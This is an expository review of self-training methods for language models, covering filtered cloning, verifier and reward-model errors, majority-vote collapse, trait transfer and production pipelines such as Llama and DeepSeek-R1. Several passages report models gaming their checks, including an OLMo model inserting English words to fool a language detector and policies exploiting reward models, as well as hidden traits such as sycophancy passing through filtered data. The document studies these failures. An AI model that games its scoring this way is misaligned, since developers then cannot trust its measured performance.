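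Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, attribute the conflicting results to how much the model has learned about a subject before reinforcement learning begins. They first taught a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using many examples of some digits and few of others, and then trained it with GRPO. Pass@k fell when GRPO used mostly the familiar digits. When it used mostly the less familiar ones, pass@k rose at first and then fell as the network forgot the familiar digits. Pass@k did not fall in this way for a network that started from random values.

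Language models reportedly show a similar pattern, in which training on hard problems does the most to extend what a model can solve but, if prolonged, damages performance on easy ones. In an unfamiliar subject, a model has few existing abilities to lose, so pass@k can rise. Current models have already been trained heavily on mathematics, so the losses there can hide the gains.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports the sceptical view. It concludes that training changes a model's final output distribution without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Such training could still make a model able to solve new problems, because changing the output probabilities can make a practically unreachable solution common.

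Neither side of the dispute denies that long training on familiar problems often lowers pass@k at large k. The claim that training cannot extend a model's abilities has weaker support, because some training schedules raise pass@256 above the base model's. Most of the evidence comes from open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so it does not show a limit on what larger training runs can achieve.

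### Loops without an outside check

Variety matters even more when the model's own answers decide the score. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. This is a form of sharpening, in which training makes a model's most likely answers even more likely. If the model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent, the wrong answer will usually be counted as correct, and training will then make the right one rarer.

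*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVOL-RL, which adds a reward for novelty. Answers that agree with the majority vote still score higher, between 0.5 and 1, while other valid answers score between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, an answer scores higher the more its reasoning differs from that of the other answers, as measured by a numerical comparison of the texts. EVOL-RL also rewards randomness in the choice of tokens and lets the probability of rare, high-scoring answers rise further before clipping. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 2024 AIME problems.

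| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 32.4 |
| TTRL on the MATH training set | 12.1 | 23.2 |
| EVOL-RL on the MATH training set | 20.7 | 47.6 |
| TTRL on the AIME problems, without answers | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| EVOL-RL on the AIME problems, without answers | 20.6 | 40.9 |

In the fourth row, pass@1 equals pass@16, so the model solved each problem either every time or never. The loop had collapsed completely on those problems, and more votes could not correct a wrong majority.

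Across all tests, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points at pass@1 and 11.8 at pass@16. The pass@16 average includes a set of four-option science questions, on which 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99 per cent of the time. Pass@16 on those questions measures little more than whether a model varies its answers, so the gains on AIME are more convincing.

The novelty reward is only partly responsible. Removing it cut pass@16 on AIME from 43.2 to 27.0 per cent when the model trained on a 500-problem subset of MATH, and from 40.9 to 35.6 per cent when the model trained on the AIME problems. In the second case, removing the reward for randomness or the looser clipping each had a larger effect, cutting pass@16 to 31.4 and 26.7 per cent respectively.

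### Preserving variety when a verifier is available

The simplest precaution is to cap the number of answers kept per problem, as ReST-EM does at ten. A cap does not prevent drift within a problem and can speed it up. For example, keeping 10 of 30 correct answers raises the expected loss of diversity per round from about 3 per cent to 10 per cent. Singh and colleagues did not test the cap separately, so its effect on pass@k is unknown.

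The effect of the cap also depends on which answers it keeps. If 24 of 30 correct answers use one method and 6 use another, a random selection of ten will contain about eight of the first and two of the second. Yuan and colleagues compared equations to keep one example of each method, which would give both methods here equal weight. This counters drift as long as both methods still appear among the samples.

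Gai and colleagues' differential smoothing pursues the same aim by changing the reward. It rewards correct answers more when the model gives them a lower probability, and it adds an extra penalty for unlikely wrong answers. In the exact theory, a suitably sized bonus replaces the odds between two correct answers with their square root, so an 80:20 split becomes 67:33.

In mathematics, differential smoothing raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points over ordinary GRPO, and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. In the comparison with 8,192 attempts, it scored 1.6 points above the base model, while GRPO scored 3.8 points below it. These experiments used GRPO, so they do not show how much the method would help filtered cloning.

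Making all answers more random is less reliable, because extra variety is useful only if there are other correct solutions to find. Gai and colleagues found that a general bonus for randomness raised pass@8 by 3.4 points on a number puzzle that averaged 15.7 correct solutions per problem, but lowered it by 9 points on logic puzzles that averaged 1.5.

When every attempt at a problem fails, none of these reward changes supplies a solution, but outside data can. Yue and colleagues found that training a model on solutions from a stronger one raised its pass@k well above the base model's. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested how little outside help is enough. They had the model attempt each training problem 256 times and chose 20 problems that it solved rarely or not at all. They trained the model on a teacher's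 solutions to these problems, then trained it with GRPO on a wider set. They repeated this three times, choosing new problems each time.

Averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The comparison does not isolate the teacher's contribution, because the method also selected harder problems for practice. Two of the three benchmarks have 30 problems each, so one problem changes the score on either by more than 3 points.

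## What happens when the score or filter is wrong

A round of reweighted cloning makes highly scored answers more common, whether or not the score measures what developers want. The guarantee that a round never lowers the average applies only to the score. If a filter passes some wrong answers, the model learns to give them. Whether later rounds correct this depends more on which wrong answers pass than on how many.

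### False positives over several rounds

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers are right, and a checker passes 95 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it keeps 190 right and 80 wrong, so about 30 per cent of the training data are wrong. A model that copied these data exactly would still be right about 70 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent.

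Suppose the checker errs at random, so that every right answer has a 95 per cent chance of passing and every wrong answer has a 10 per cent chance. Each exact round then multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, and wrong answers soon become rare.

Now suppose the checker always passes one kind of wrong answer and rejects all the others. If that kind makes up 8 per cent of the model's answers, the first batch again contains 190 right answers and 80 wrong ones. After that round, however, every wrong answer the model gives is the kind the checker passes.

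| Exact rounds | Random errors: right answers | Random errors: pass rate | One kind always passes: right answers | One kind always passes: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 27.0% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 69.8% | 70.4% | 96.5% |
| 2 | 95.8% | 91.4% | 69.3% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 94.6% | 68.2% | 96.6% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 95.0% | 47.3% | 97.6% |

With the systematic error, accuracy falls after the first round while the pass rate rises slowly, because the favoured wrong answers pass slightly more often than right ones. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see no problem. If the checker also rejected the same right answers every time, the shares would stay at 70 and 30 per cent permanently.

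*Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises a checker by the rate at which it passes right answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones, here 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. In its model of reinforcement learning, noise mainly changes the speed of learning as long as this difference is positive. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced the predicted boundary at a difference of zero. In filtered cloning with random errors, an answer's expected weight is 0.10 + 0.85·r, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The 0.10 term makes the model imitate its own unfiltered output, which on average changes nothing at the first step. The 0.85·r term is the true signal at 85 per cent strength. For the wrong answers that always pass, the difference is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, but averaging over all wrong answers hides this.

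*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compares the GRPO updates computed from correct and corrupted labels on the same set of answers from a small Qwen3 model. Flipping up to 30 per cent of the labels at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. Flipping 20 per cent by a rule based on answer length reduced the cosine between the two directions to 0.29, where 1 means identical. At 31 per cent it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. Errors that follow a common rule add up across problems, whereas random errors push the model in different directions and cancel out.

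Wrongly rejecting right answers usually does less damage, although it can have odd effects. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a checker that rejected every answer written in English. Training started slowly, but a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. An OLMo model instead inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model has nothing to learn from in that subject, and its performance there can at best stay the same.

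### Learned reward models

A reward model tends to overrate the same kinds of answer on every prompt, so its errors resemble the length rule more than random flips. In the same measurements by Wilson and colleagues, an off-the-shelf reward model gave a cosine of 0.98. This deviation is small for one update, but it does not average out over larger batches.

Gulcehre and colleagues had people rate ReST's translations from 0 to 6, with each shown beside a translation from plain cloning. The raters preferred every ReST variant to cloning, but they gave the highest ratings to models trained with a single Grow step, while the reward model's scores kept rising with a second.

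Gulcehre and colleagues found that the reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from the one that produced the original data. The variant with a learned state value and a KL penalty did well with human raters despite its lower reward scores. This fits their explanation, but the variant changed two things at once, so the penalty may not fully account for the result.

Sampling 200 translations from a ReST model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest raised the average score to the maximum possible, above that of the human reference translations. Given the reward model's disagreement with human raters, it is at least as likely that the score had stopped measuring quality at the top of its range as that the ReST model had surpassed the human translators.

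ReST still seems to have exploited its reward model less than PPO did. With a similar amount of training data, PPO lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by nearly 8 points, while ReST left it unchanged. One possible reason is that each ReST batch comes from a fixed policy, so the model cannot exploit a flaw in the score further until the next Grow step.

As a remedy, Gulcehre and colleagues propose having people rate samples from the latest policy, then fine-tuning the reward model on those ratings before the next Grow step. They compare this to 2022 work on chat assistants by Bai and colleagues and by Glaese and colleagues. They leave the experiment to future work, so their results don't show how many more useful rounds a refreshed reward model would allow.

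There is better evidence that an unchanged scorer gets worse as the model it scores improves. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept the same judge while varying the model that wrote the answers. They found that filtering helped less as that model became more capable, because its mistakes were harder to detect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, cites a checker without reference answers that rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong one's. If it passed 95 per cent of right answers from both models, each exact round would multiply the odds of a right answer by about 3 for the weak model but only 1.1 for the strong one. The worked example is therefore optimistic in keeping error rates fixed from round to round. Refreshing the reward model addresses this problem directly, but it brings back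 the cost of human ratings that the loop was supposed to reduce.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A check on the final answer accepts solutions that are right by luck as well as those that are soundly reasoned. On a question with five options, a random guess passes one time in five. If a model reasons soundly on 30 per cent of such questions and guesses on the rest, the filter keeps 44 per cent of its solutions, and about a third of those contain worthless reasoning.

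STaR's hints make this worse. A model that has seen the answer can end on it regardless of the reasoning it wrote, so checking the final answer tests almost nothing. This probably explains the faulty reasoning that Singh and colleagues found when they tried hints. More rounds do not remove such solutions, because a bad argument that reliably ends in the right answer passes the check every time.

Luck also affects agents that choose whether to look something up. In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) used ReST to teach a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model when to search and when to admit doubt. Three copies of the model worked together on factual questions. One had no tools and asked the other two for help. One helper could search Wikipedia, and the other could search a medical database. The helpers could answer with confidence or mark their answers as uncertain.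 All three shared a reward for a correct final answer, minus a small penalty for each search.

That penalty makes an ordinary filter more likely to favour lucky guesses. Suppose guessing succeeds on 4 of 16 attempts, and searching succeeds on 12 of 16 with a penalty of 0.05 per search. A lucky guess earns a reward of 1.0 and a successful search earns 0.95, but guesses average 0.25 and searches average 0.70. Keeping the best attempt would therefore teach the model to guess, much as a high threshold favours the gambling arm of the slot machine described earlier.

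Eisenstein and colleagues therefore grouped the 32 attempts at each question by their sequence of actions, such as asking, searching and answering. They chose the sequence with the highest average reward, then the best attempt within it. The average serves as a simple critic, so there is no second network to train.

After three rounds, the helper with the medical database searched on 23 per cent of biomedical questions, compared with 98 per cent for the same model with only a few examples in its prompt. Accuracy, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, hardly changed (0.568 against 0.577). These figures reflect the whole method, so they do not isolate the benefit of averaging. Averaging protects only the choice of actions, so an answer with a lucky argument inside a good sequence can still enter the training data.

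### When the model scores itself

Some loops dispense with outside checks and let the model judge its own answers. Song and colleagues measure whether this can work by the generation-verification gap:

gap = average true score after reweighting by the model's own judgement − average true score before

In the worked example, the gap would be 70.4 − 20 = 50.4 points. A gap of zero means the answers a model approves are no better than the ones it rejects. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement, because a model that is already right 99 per cent of the time can gain at most one point.

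In one study, models of many sizes each generated 128 answers per question and graded their own answers. Almost no grading method gave the smallest models a positive gap on school mathematics. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

The task mattered as much as model size. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 per cent correctly but had a gap of less than one point, presumably because recognising a right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a grid is much easier than completing it, the same model solved 9 per cent and had a gap of 17 points. Smaller models in that family gained nothing on sudoku, so a task being easy to check helps only if the model is able to do the checking.

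When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. They suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. For the two smaller models, part of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format, which is a reason to measure the gap as well as accuracy.

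Combining several kinds of self-check helped modestly. The largest Qwen-2 model had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points with each of three checks alone, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. *The Future of Facts* (2026) studies the gap for factual knowledge, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses a positive gap as the condition for continuing to train on majority votes.

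In the exact theory, one round of cloning on majority answers makes a single answer as accurate as the vote, and further rounds add nothing. Shafayat and colleagues note that earlier projects of this kind typically stopped after one or a few rounds. Shafayat and colleagues instead used a policy-gradient method and took a new vote among 32 answers to each problem at every update.

On two of three training sets, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached about the same peak accuracy as one trained on the true answers. On the third, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy stopped rising after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. The model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Its self-assigned reward jumped at that point because identical answers always match the majority vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*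 (2026) describes a similar case, where a model answered 0 to both a chemistry and a physics problem although its working contained the right results.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on the vote pushes the probability of a prompt's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. This explains why the model becomes certain of one answer to each problem, but not why all the problems end with the same answer, since the most likely answer initially differs between problems. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) cites work by Ding that attributes the collapse seen with many training problems to the parameters those problems share.

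Sharing parameters also helps early in training. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors of majority votes differed from problem to problem and cancelled like random noise. Their model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 hard test problems. After 20 updates it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. The model had not trained on those problems, so the improvement came from training on other problems.

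True answers were still a better reward than votes, raising majority-vote accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH from 74.7 to 84.5 per cent, compared with 77.2 per cent for votes. Wilson and colleagues do not analyse the later stage of training, when the vote-trained model's outputs became much more random. Their results and the collapse are compatible if the errors start out specific to each problem and later become common to all of them. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find when performance peaks, so training on votes still needs some outside checking.

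### Traits that pass through a filter

A filter acts only on what it measures. If 5 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong answers have a flattering tone, 5 per cent of the answers will still be flattering after a perfect check for correctness removes the wrong ones. A person reading the data could notice the flattery, but some traits pass from one model to another through text in which no reader would look for them.

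Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Feng, Springer and colleagues describe and extend the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). The researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers in the requested format and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student, which started as the same model without the instruction, often came to prefer owls. In a version with cats, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that the student named the cat in 91.1 per cent of responses, against 2.9 per cent for a student of an unbiased teacher. According to *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the original experiments also used code and reasoning traces, which self-training loops also produce.

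Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened when the instructions at test time differed from those in training.

Feng and colleagues reply that Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for LoRA additions of every size. Feng's group tuned the rate for each size and found that the smallest additions transferred the preference best. On 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, the smallest additions raised the preference to 87 per cent, while training all the weights left it at 3 per cent. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred it strongly, so the effect is not confined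 to LoRA, though it depends on the training set-up. Penalties that kept the weights close to their starting values strengthened the transfer, so developers can't assume that small weight changes will prevent it.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits transfer most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. A self-training loop always meets this condition, but copying a quirk of the first model from round to round does not necessarily strengthen it.

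In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow when each model is trained on the previous model's output. They fine-tuned models on a few examples of one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. Each model then answered requests for advice, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. With enough data, one trait persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. In a version that used free-form documents instead of answers, the researchers counted a trait as amplified if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale after several rounds. Only 12 of 270 runs met this criterion.

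The exceptions were fragile. Optimism grew in a model that started from 24 examples and faded in one that started from 26. One such run was repeated with ten new random seeds, and none reproduced the growth. Amplified traits also tended to ruin the text, and one model ended up writing little but lucky emojis.

With DPO, by contrast, traits grew reliably, often while the text stayed coherent. In each round, Roe and colleagues trained the latest version of a model to prefer its own answers to those of the original model. Restarting from the original model in each round mostly stopped the growth, even though the preference data still favoured the trait.

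The two lines of research are compatible because they cover different situations. Cloud and colleagues studied one generation, in which the student started without the trait and a filter had removed every visible sign of it from the data. Roe and colleagues studied many generations, starting from a model that already had the trait and often showed it plainly in its answers, and they did not filter the supervised data by a score. A trait can survive a filter and still be no stronger in the student than in the teacher. Roe and colleagues' experiments are also small, with short conversations, 12 test questions per trait and models from two families.

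Neither design covers a loop whose score happens to favour the trait. Suppose 5 per cent of answers are flattering, and a reward model passes 60 per cent of those but only 50 per cent of the rest. Each exact round then multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.2, and after ten rounds about a quarter of answers are flattering. Restarting from the original model would not prevent this in the exact theory, because the selected data carry the change forward.

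## What developers report from production training

In production, developers usually use filtered cloning as one step in a longer pipeline. Meta relied mainly on it to improve its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. DeepSeek placed it between two stages of reinforcement learning in early 2025. Developers who published their methods in 2026 mostly use fine-tuning, often on answers from other companies' models, as a warm start for reinforcement learning. Many then merge several specialised models by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token.

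### Llama 2 and Llama 3

*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat model. Up to the fourth, Meta used only rejection sampling, fine-tuning on whichever answer to each prompt a reward model scored highest. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the answers, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on its best ones. After the fourth version, Meta added a PPO stage.

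Meta kept collecting new human preferences and used them to train better reward models. Gulcehre and colleagues later proposed the same remedy for ReST. To check for exploitation of the reward model, Meta compared that model's scores with those of a second reward model trained on public data. The scores had not diverged, and Meta suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason.

The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Until then, each round had used only samples from the round before. Meta began adding the best samples from all earlier rounds and reports, without giving figures, that this solved the problem. Meta suspected that the model had been forgetting, but accumulating data also slows drift in theory, and Meta did not separate the two causes. In the final human evaluation, raters preferred the largest model to ChatGPT on 36 per cent of prompts and called 31.5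 per cent a tie. That result includes the effect of PPO.

For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds, each with rejection sampling and fine-tuning followed by DPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the current model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and a reward model chose one. Meta also generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for programming. Three of its remarks concern what filtering contributed:

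- Training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own programming answers did not help and could make it worse. Meta then checked solutions with a parser and unit tests, had the model revise the failures, and kept only dialogues that passed every check. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first and correct after revision.
- Meta did not use rejection sampling to teach the use of tools such as search engines, because it saw no gain on its benchmarks.
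- For other programming data, an earlier Llama 3 model judged correctness and style, and Meta kept only perfect scores. Benchmark results fell, mainly because this filter removed too many hard prompts. Meta recovered the loss by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed.

The first remark is consistent with the theory that a model gains nothing from imitating its own unfiltered output. The third resembles the failure of strict filters on Humanoid Run, which left too few examples to train on. Meta gives no scores for any of the three, so the sizes of these effects are unknown.

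### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. It solved hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the four stages that followed:

1. Fine-tune the base model on thousands of worked examples, including correct and readable answers from R1-Zero that another model polished and people checked.
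2. Train the result with GRPO, mainly on reasoning.
3. Sample several answers per prompt from that model, keep the correct and readable ones, and fine-tune on about 600,000 of them plus about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks.
4. Train with GRPO again, now with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

The first and third stages therefore both use filtered cloning. DeepSeek scored the third-stage answers with rules where possible, and otherwise used the older DeepSeek-V3 model to compare them with a reference answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that the third stage started again from the base model, as each round of ReST-EM did. The table gives scores after each stage.

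| Benchmark | Stage 1: first fine-tuning | Stage 2: GRPO | Stage 3: filtered fine-tuning | Stage 4: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preference) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
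| SimpleQA (facts) | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

The stage 3 model matched the stage 2 model in mathematics and competitive programming without any reinforcement learning of its own, so imitation was enough to pass these skills on to a fresh copy of the base model. The four-point gain on AIME amounts to about one problem, which is too little to show that filtering improved the skills beyond the stage 2 model's level. DeepSeek attributes the larger gains in code editing and user preference to the non-reasoning and software-engineering examples it added at the same stage.

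Other developers use reinforcement learning to produce fine-tuning data in a similar way. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes ByteDance's training of a model that handles images and text. The latest reinforcement-learning model attempted new, harder prompts, and its correct answers were added to the fine-tuning data for the next version, which then began reinforcement learning from a better starting point. ByteDance repeated this cycle four times. It checked the answers with the same verifiers it used in reinforcement learning and also filtered out endless repetition and overthinking. ByteDance reports consistent improvement, but some of it could come from the new prompts added in each cycle.

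In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the developers sampled four answers to each question from the model produced by a first stage of reinforcement learning. They kept about a million answers and retrained the original pretraining checkpoint on them before a second stage. The paper says they did this because reinforcement learning is an expensive way to extend reasoning to many more questions. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) also describes adding successful attempts from preliminary reinforcement-learning runs to the fine-tuning data.

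### Fine-tuning as a warm start

Much of the fine-tuning data for open models now comes from other developers' models. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA used 3.7 million mathematics solutions from two DeepSeek models and 3.5 million programming solutions from an open OpenAI model, selected by rejection sampling. NVIDIA's filters often check more than whether the answer is right, which removes some of the bad habits that a check on the outcome would miss. For programs that run on graphics processors, it discarded candidates that failed to compile or gave wrong results, then kept the fastest of the rest. For software repair, it dropped attempts that edited code without running any tests or kept repeating the same steps, even if they completed the task.

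*Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning on 5.27 million examples, about half of them mathematics and programming data distilled from other models. The developers then trained four specialists by reinforcement learning on between 8,500 and 35,500 prompts each. With 16 answers per prompt and several passes over the data, the specialists generated about 3.1 million answers. Merging the specialists took another 51,200 answers.

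Fine-tuning can be more than a warm start for reinforcement learning. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a model trained only with fine-tuning beat the public GLM-4.5-Air, which also had reinforcement learning, by 6.6 and 3.5 points on two years of AIME, but scored 5.7 points lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The two models learned from different data, so these results do not show how fine-tuning compares with reinforcement learning in general.

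Fine-tuning usually comes before reinforcement learning, but *K2-Horizon* (2026) fine-tuned three of its models afterwards, mainly on attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. One phase used every attempt without checking whether it was correct, which makes it unweighted behaviour cloning of other models.

### Merging specialists by on-policy distillation

Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once gives each kind only a small part of every batch. Developers therefore train separate specialists, for example in mathematics, programming and web search, and then have to combine them. One way is to collect the specialists' best answers and clone them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the relevant specialist rates each token:

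signal for a token = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 20 per cent and the teacher gives it 60, the signal is log 3, or +1.1. If the teacher gives it only 2 per cent, the signal is −2.3. Training makes tokens with positive signals more likely and those with negative signals less likely. This reduces the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, measured on the student's own text.

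Unlike a filter, this signal can encourage one step of an answer and discourage the next, and wrong answers are as usable as right ones. Distillation also needs no verifier of its own. *Motif 3* (2026) switches off verifier rewards at this stage, having already used them to train the specialists.

Merging specialist models through on-policy distillation spread quickly in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that distilling from more than ten specialists "entirely replaced" a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, though each specialist still went through fine-tuning and then GRPO. NVIDIA also merged more than ten specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra, whereas its earlier *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) used consecutive stages of reinforcement learning. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merger of twelve specialists, Motif 3 combines seven, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)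 describes a merger of two, one for agent tasks and one for helpfulness and safety.

Developers also use distillation for other purposes. *GLM-5* (2026) uses earlier versions of the same model as teachers to recover skills lost over successive stages of reinforcement learning. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Qwen3's developers used distillation to train smaller models from larger ones. Meta had used rejection-sampled answers for the same purpose in 2023.

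There is no standard order of stages. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts distillation before reinforcement learning, while *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) distils its specialists into one model and uses further reinforcement learning to build the generalist. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) covers two models released together, and only Super had a distillation stage.

NVIDIA published scores for Nemotron 3 Ultra after each stage. The teacher column gives the score of the specialist in that subject.

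| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | First distillation | Second distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command line) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
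| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The training stages after fine-tuning raised the model's competitive programming score by only 3.5 points. They raised scores much more on tasks that require many actions, and tripled the score on web research.

Distillation closed only 17 per cent of the gap between student and teacher on Humanity's Last Exam. The teacher had received extra fine-tuning on a large set of solutions, mostly written by a stronger DeepSeek model, that the student had not been trained on. NVIDIA's explanation is that a teacher can only score what the student generates, so it gives little help with lines of reasoning that the student rarely produces. Cloning does not have this limit, because it trains the student directly on the missing solutions.

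NVIDIA found that it needed some cloning to make distillation work well. Before distilling, it briefly fine-tuned the student on examples from the teachers' training data. On BrowseComp, the student's score rose from 31.0 to 44.4 with this warm-up, but only to 33.0 without it. On GDPval, a set of office tasks, it rose from 28.9 to 46.7 with the warm-up and to 35.3 without. The warm-up made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam. NVIDIA believes the warm-up brings the student's answers closer to what the teachers can judge reliably. NVIDIA didn't publish scores for the student after the warm-up alone, so the cloning may also have raised performance directly.

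Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison of teachers in *Train4Merge*. They trained specialists from the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, some by fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning, and compared those with similar scores. Students learned more from the reinforcement-learning teachers in all three areas tested: agent tasks, reasoning and perception. The students' most likely tokens also came to overlap more, or more quickly, with those of the reinforcement-learning teachers, which fits NVIDIA's explanation. A specialist trained by cloning may therefore be a worse teacher for distillation than its own score suggests.

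It is less certain that distillation has to be on-policy. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on text not written by the student worked as well as on-policy distillation, and averaging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. In the paper's own experiments with models that handle several media, merging weights closed 67 per cent of the gap to the teachers before any distillation. DeepSeek argues that distillation avoids the loss of performance that often comes with merging weights. When distilling, DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible token because it finds this more stable, but NVIDIA got worse results on some agent tasks when it tried to match more than the sampled token.

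### How far technical reports count as evidence

Production reports show that filtered cloning works at full scale alongside other methods. They rarely show how much it contributes, because a new training stage usually brings new prompts, new data and more compute as well as a different training method. The third stage of DeepSeek-R1 is an example.

Rufus-Air's developers say they did not track one set of benchmarks across every stage, so they do not attribute changes between stages to any single stage. They say their order of stages worked, but that they had not shown it to be the best. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the literature poorly documents how developers choose prompts and reward models for rejection sampling, and where they place it in the training sequence.

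A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same number of its own answers, one copy on filtered answers and the other on a random selection. Meta's remark about its largest Llama 3 model comes closest, but Meta gives no figures and changed the data-generation process when it added the checks. NVIDIA gives figures for its warm-up test, but that test measures the effect of cloning the teachers' data, not the student's own filtered answers. Developers also seldom publish failed recipes, although NVIDIA and Meta each describe a few.

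### Training conduct with written rules

Developers also use filtered cloning to change how a model behaves. In an early example, Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before risky prompts to Llama 2 to get safer answers. It used a safety reward model to select the answers that the instruction seemed to have improved, then fine-tuned Llama 2 on them with the instruction removed.

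OpenAI's deliberative alignment extends this to reasoning models and detailed guidelines. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) outlines the steps:

1. Give a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant safety guidelines, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer.
2. Remove the guidelines from the prompt.
3. Score the examples with a reward model and discard the poor ones.
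4. Fine-tune a model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers.
5. In many cases, continue with reinforcement learning.

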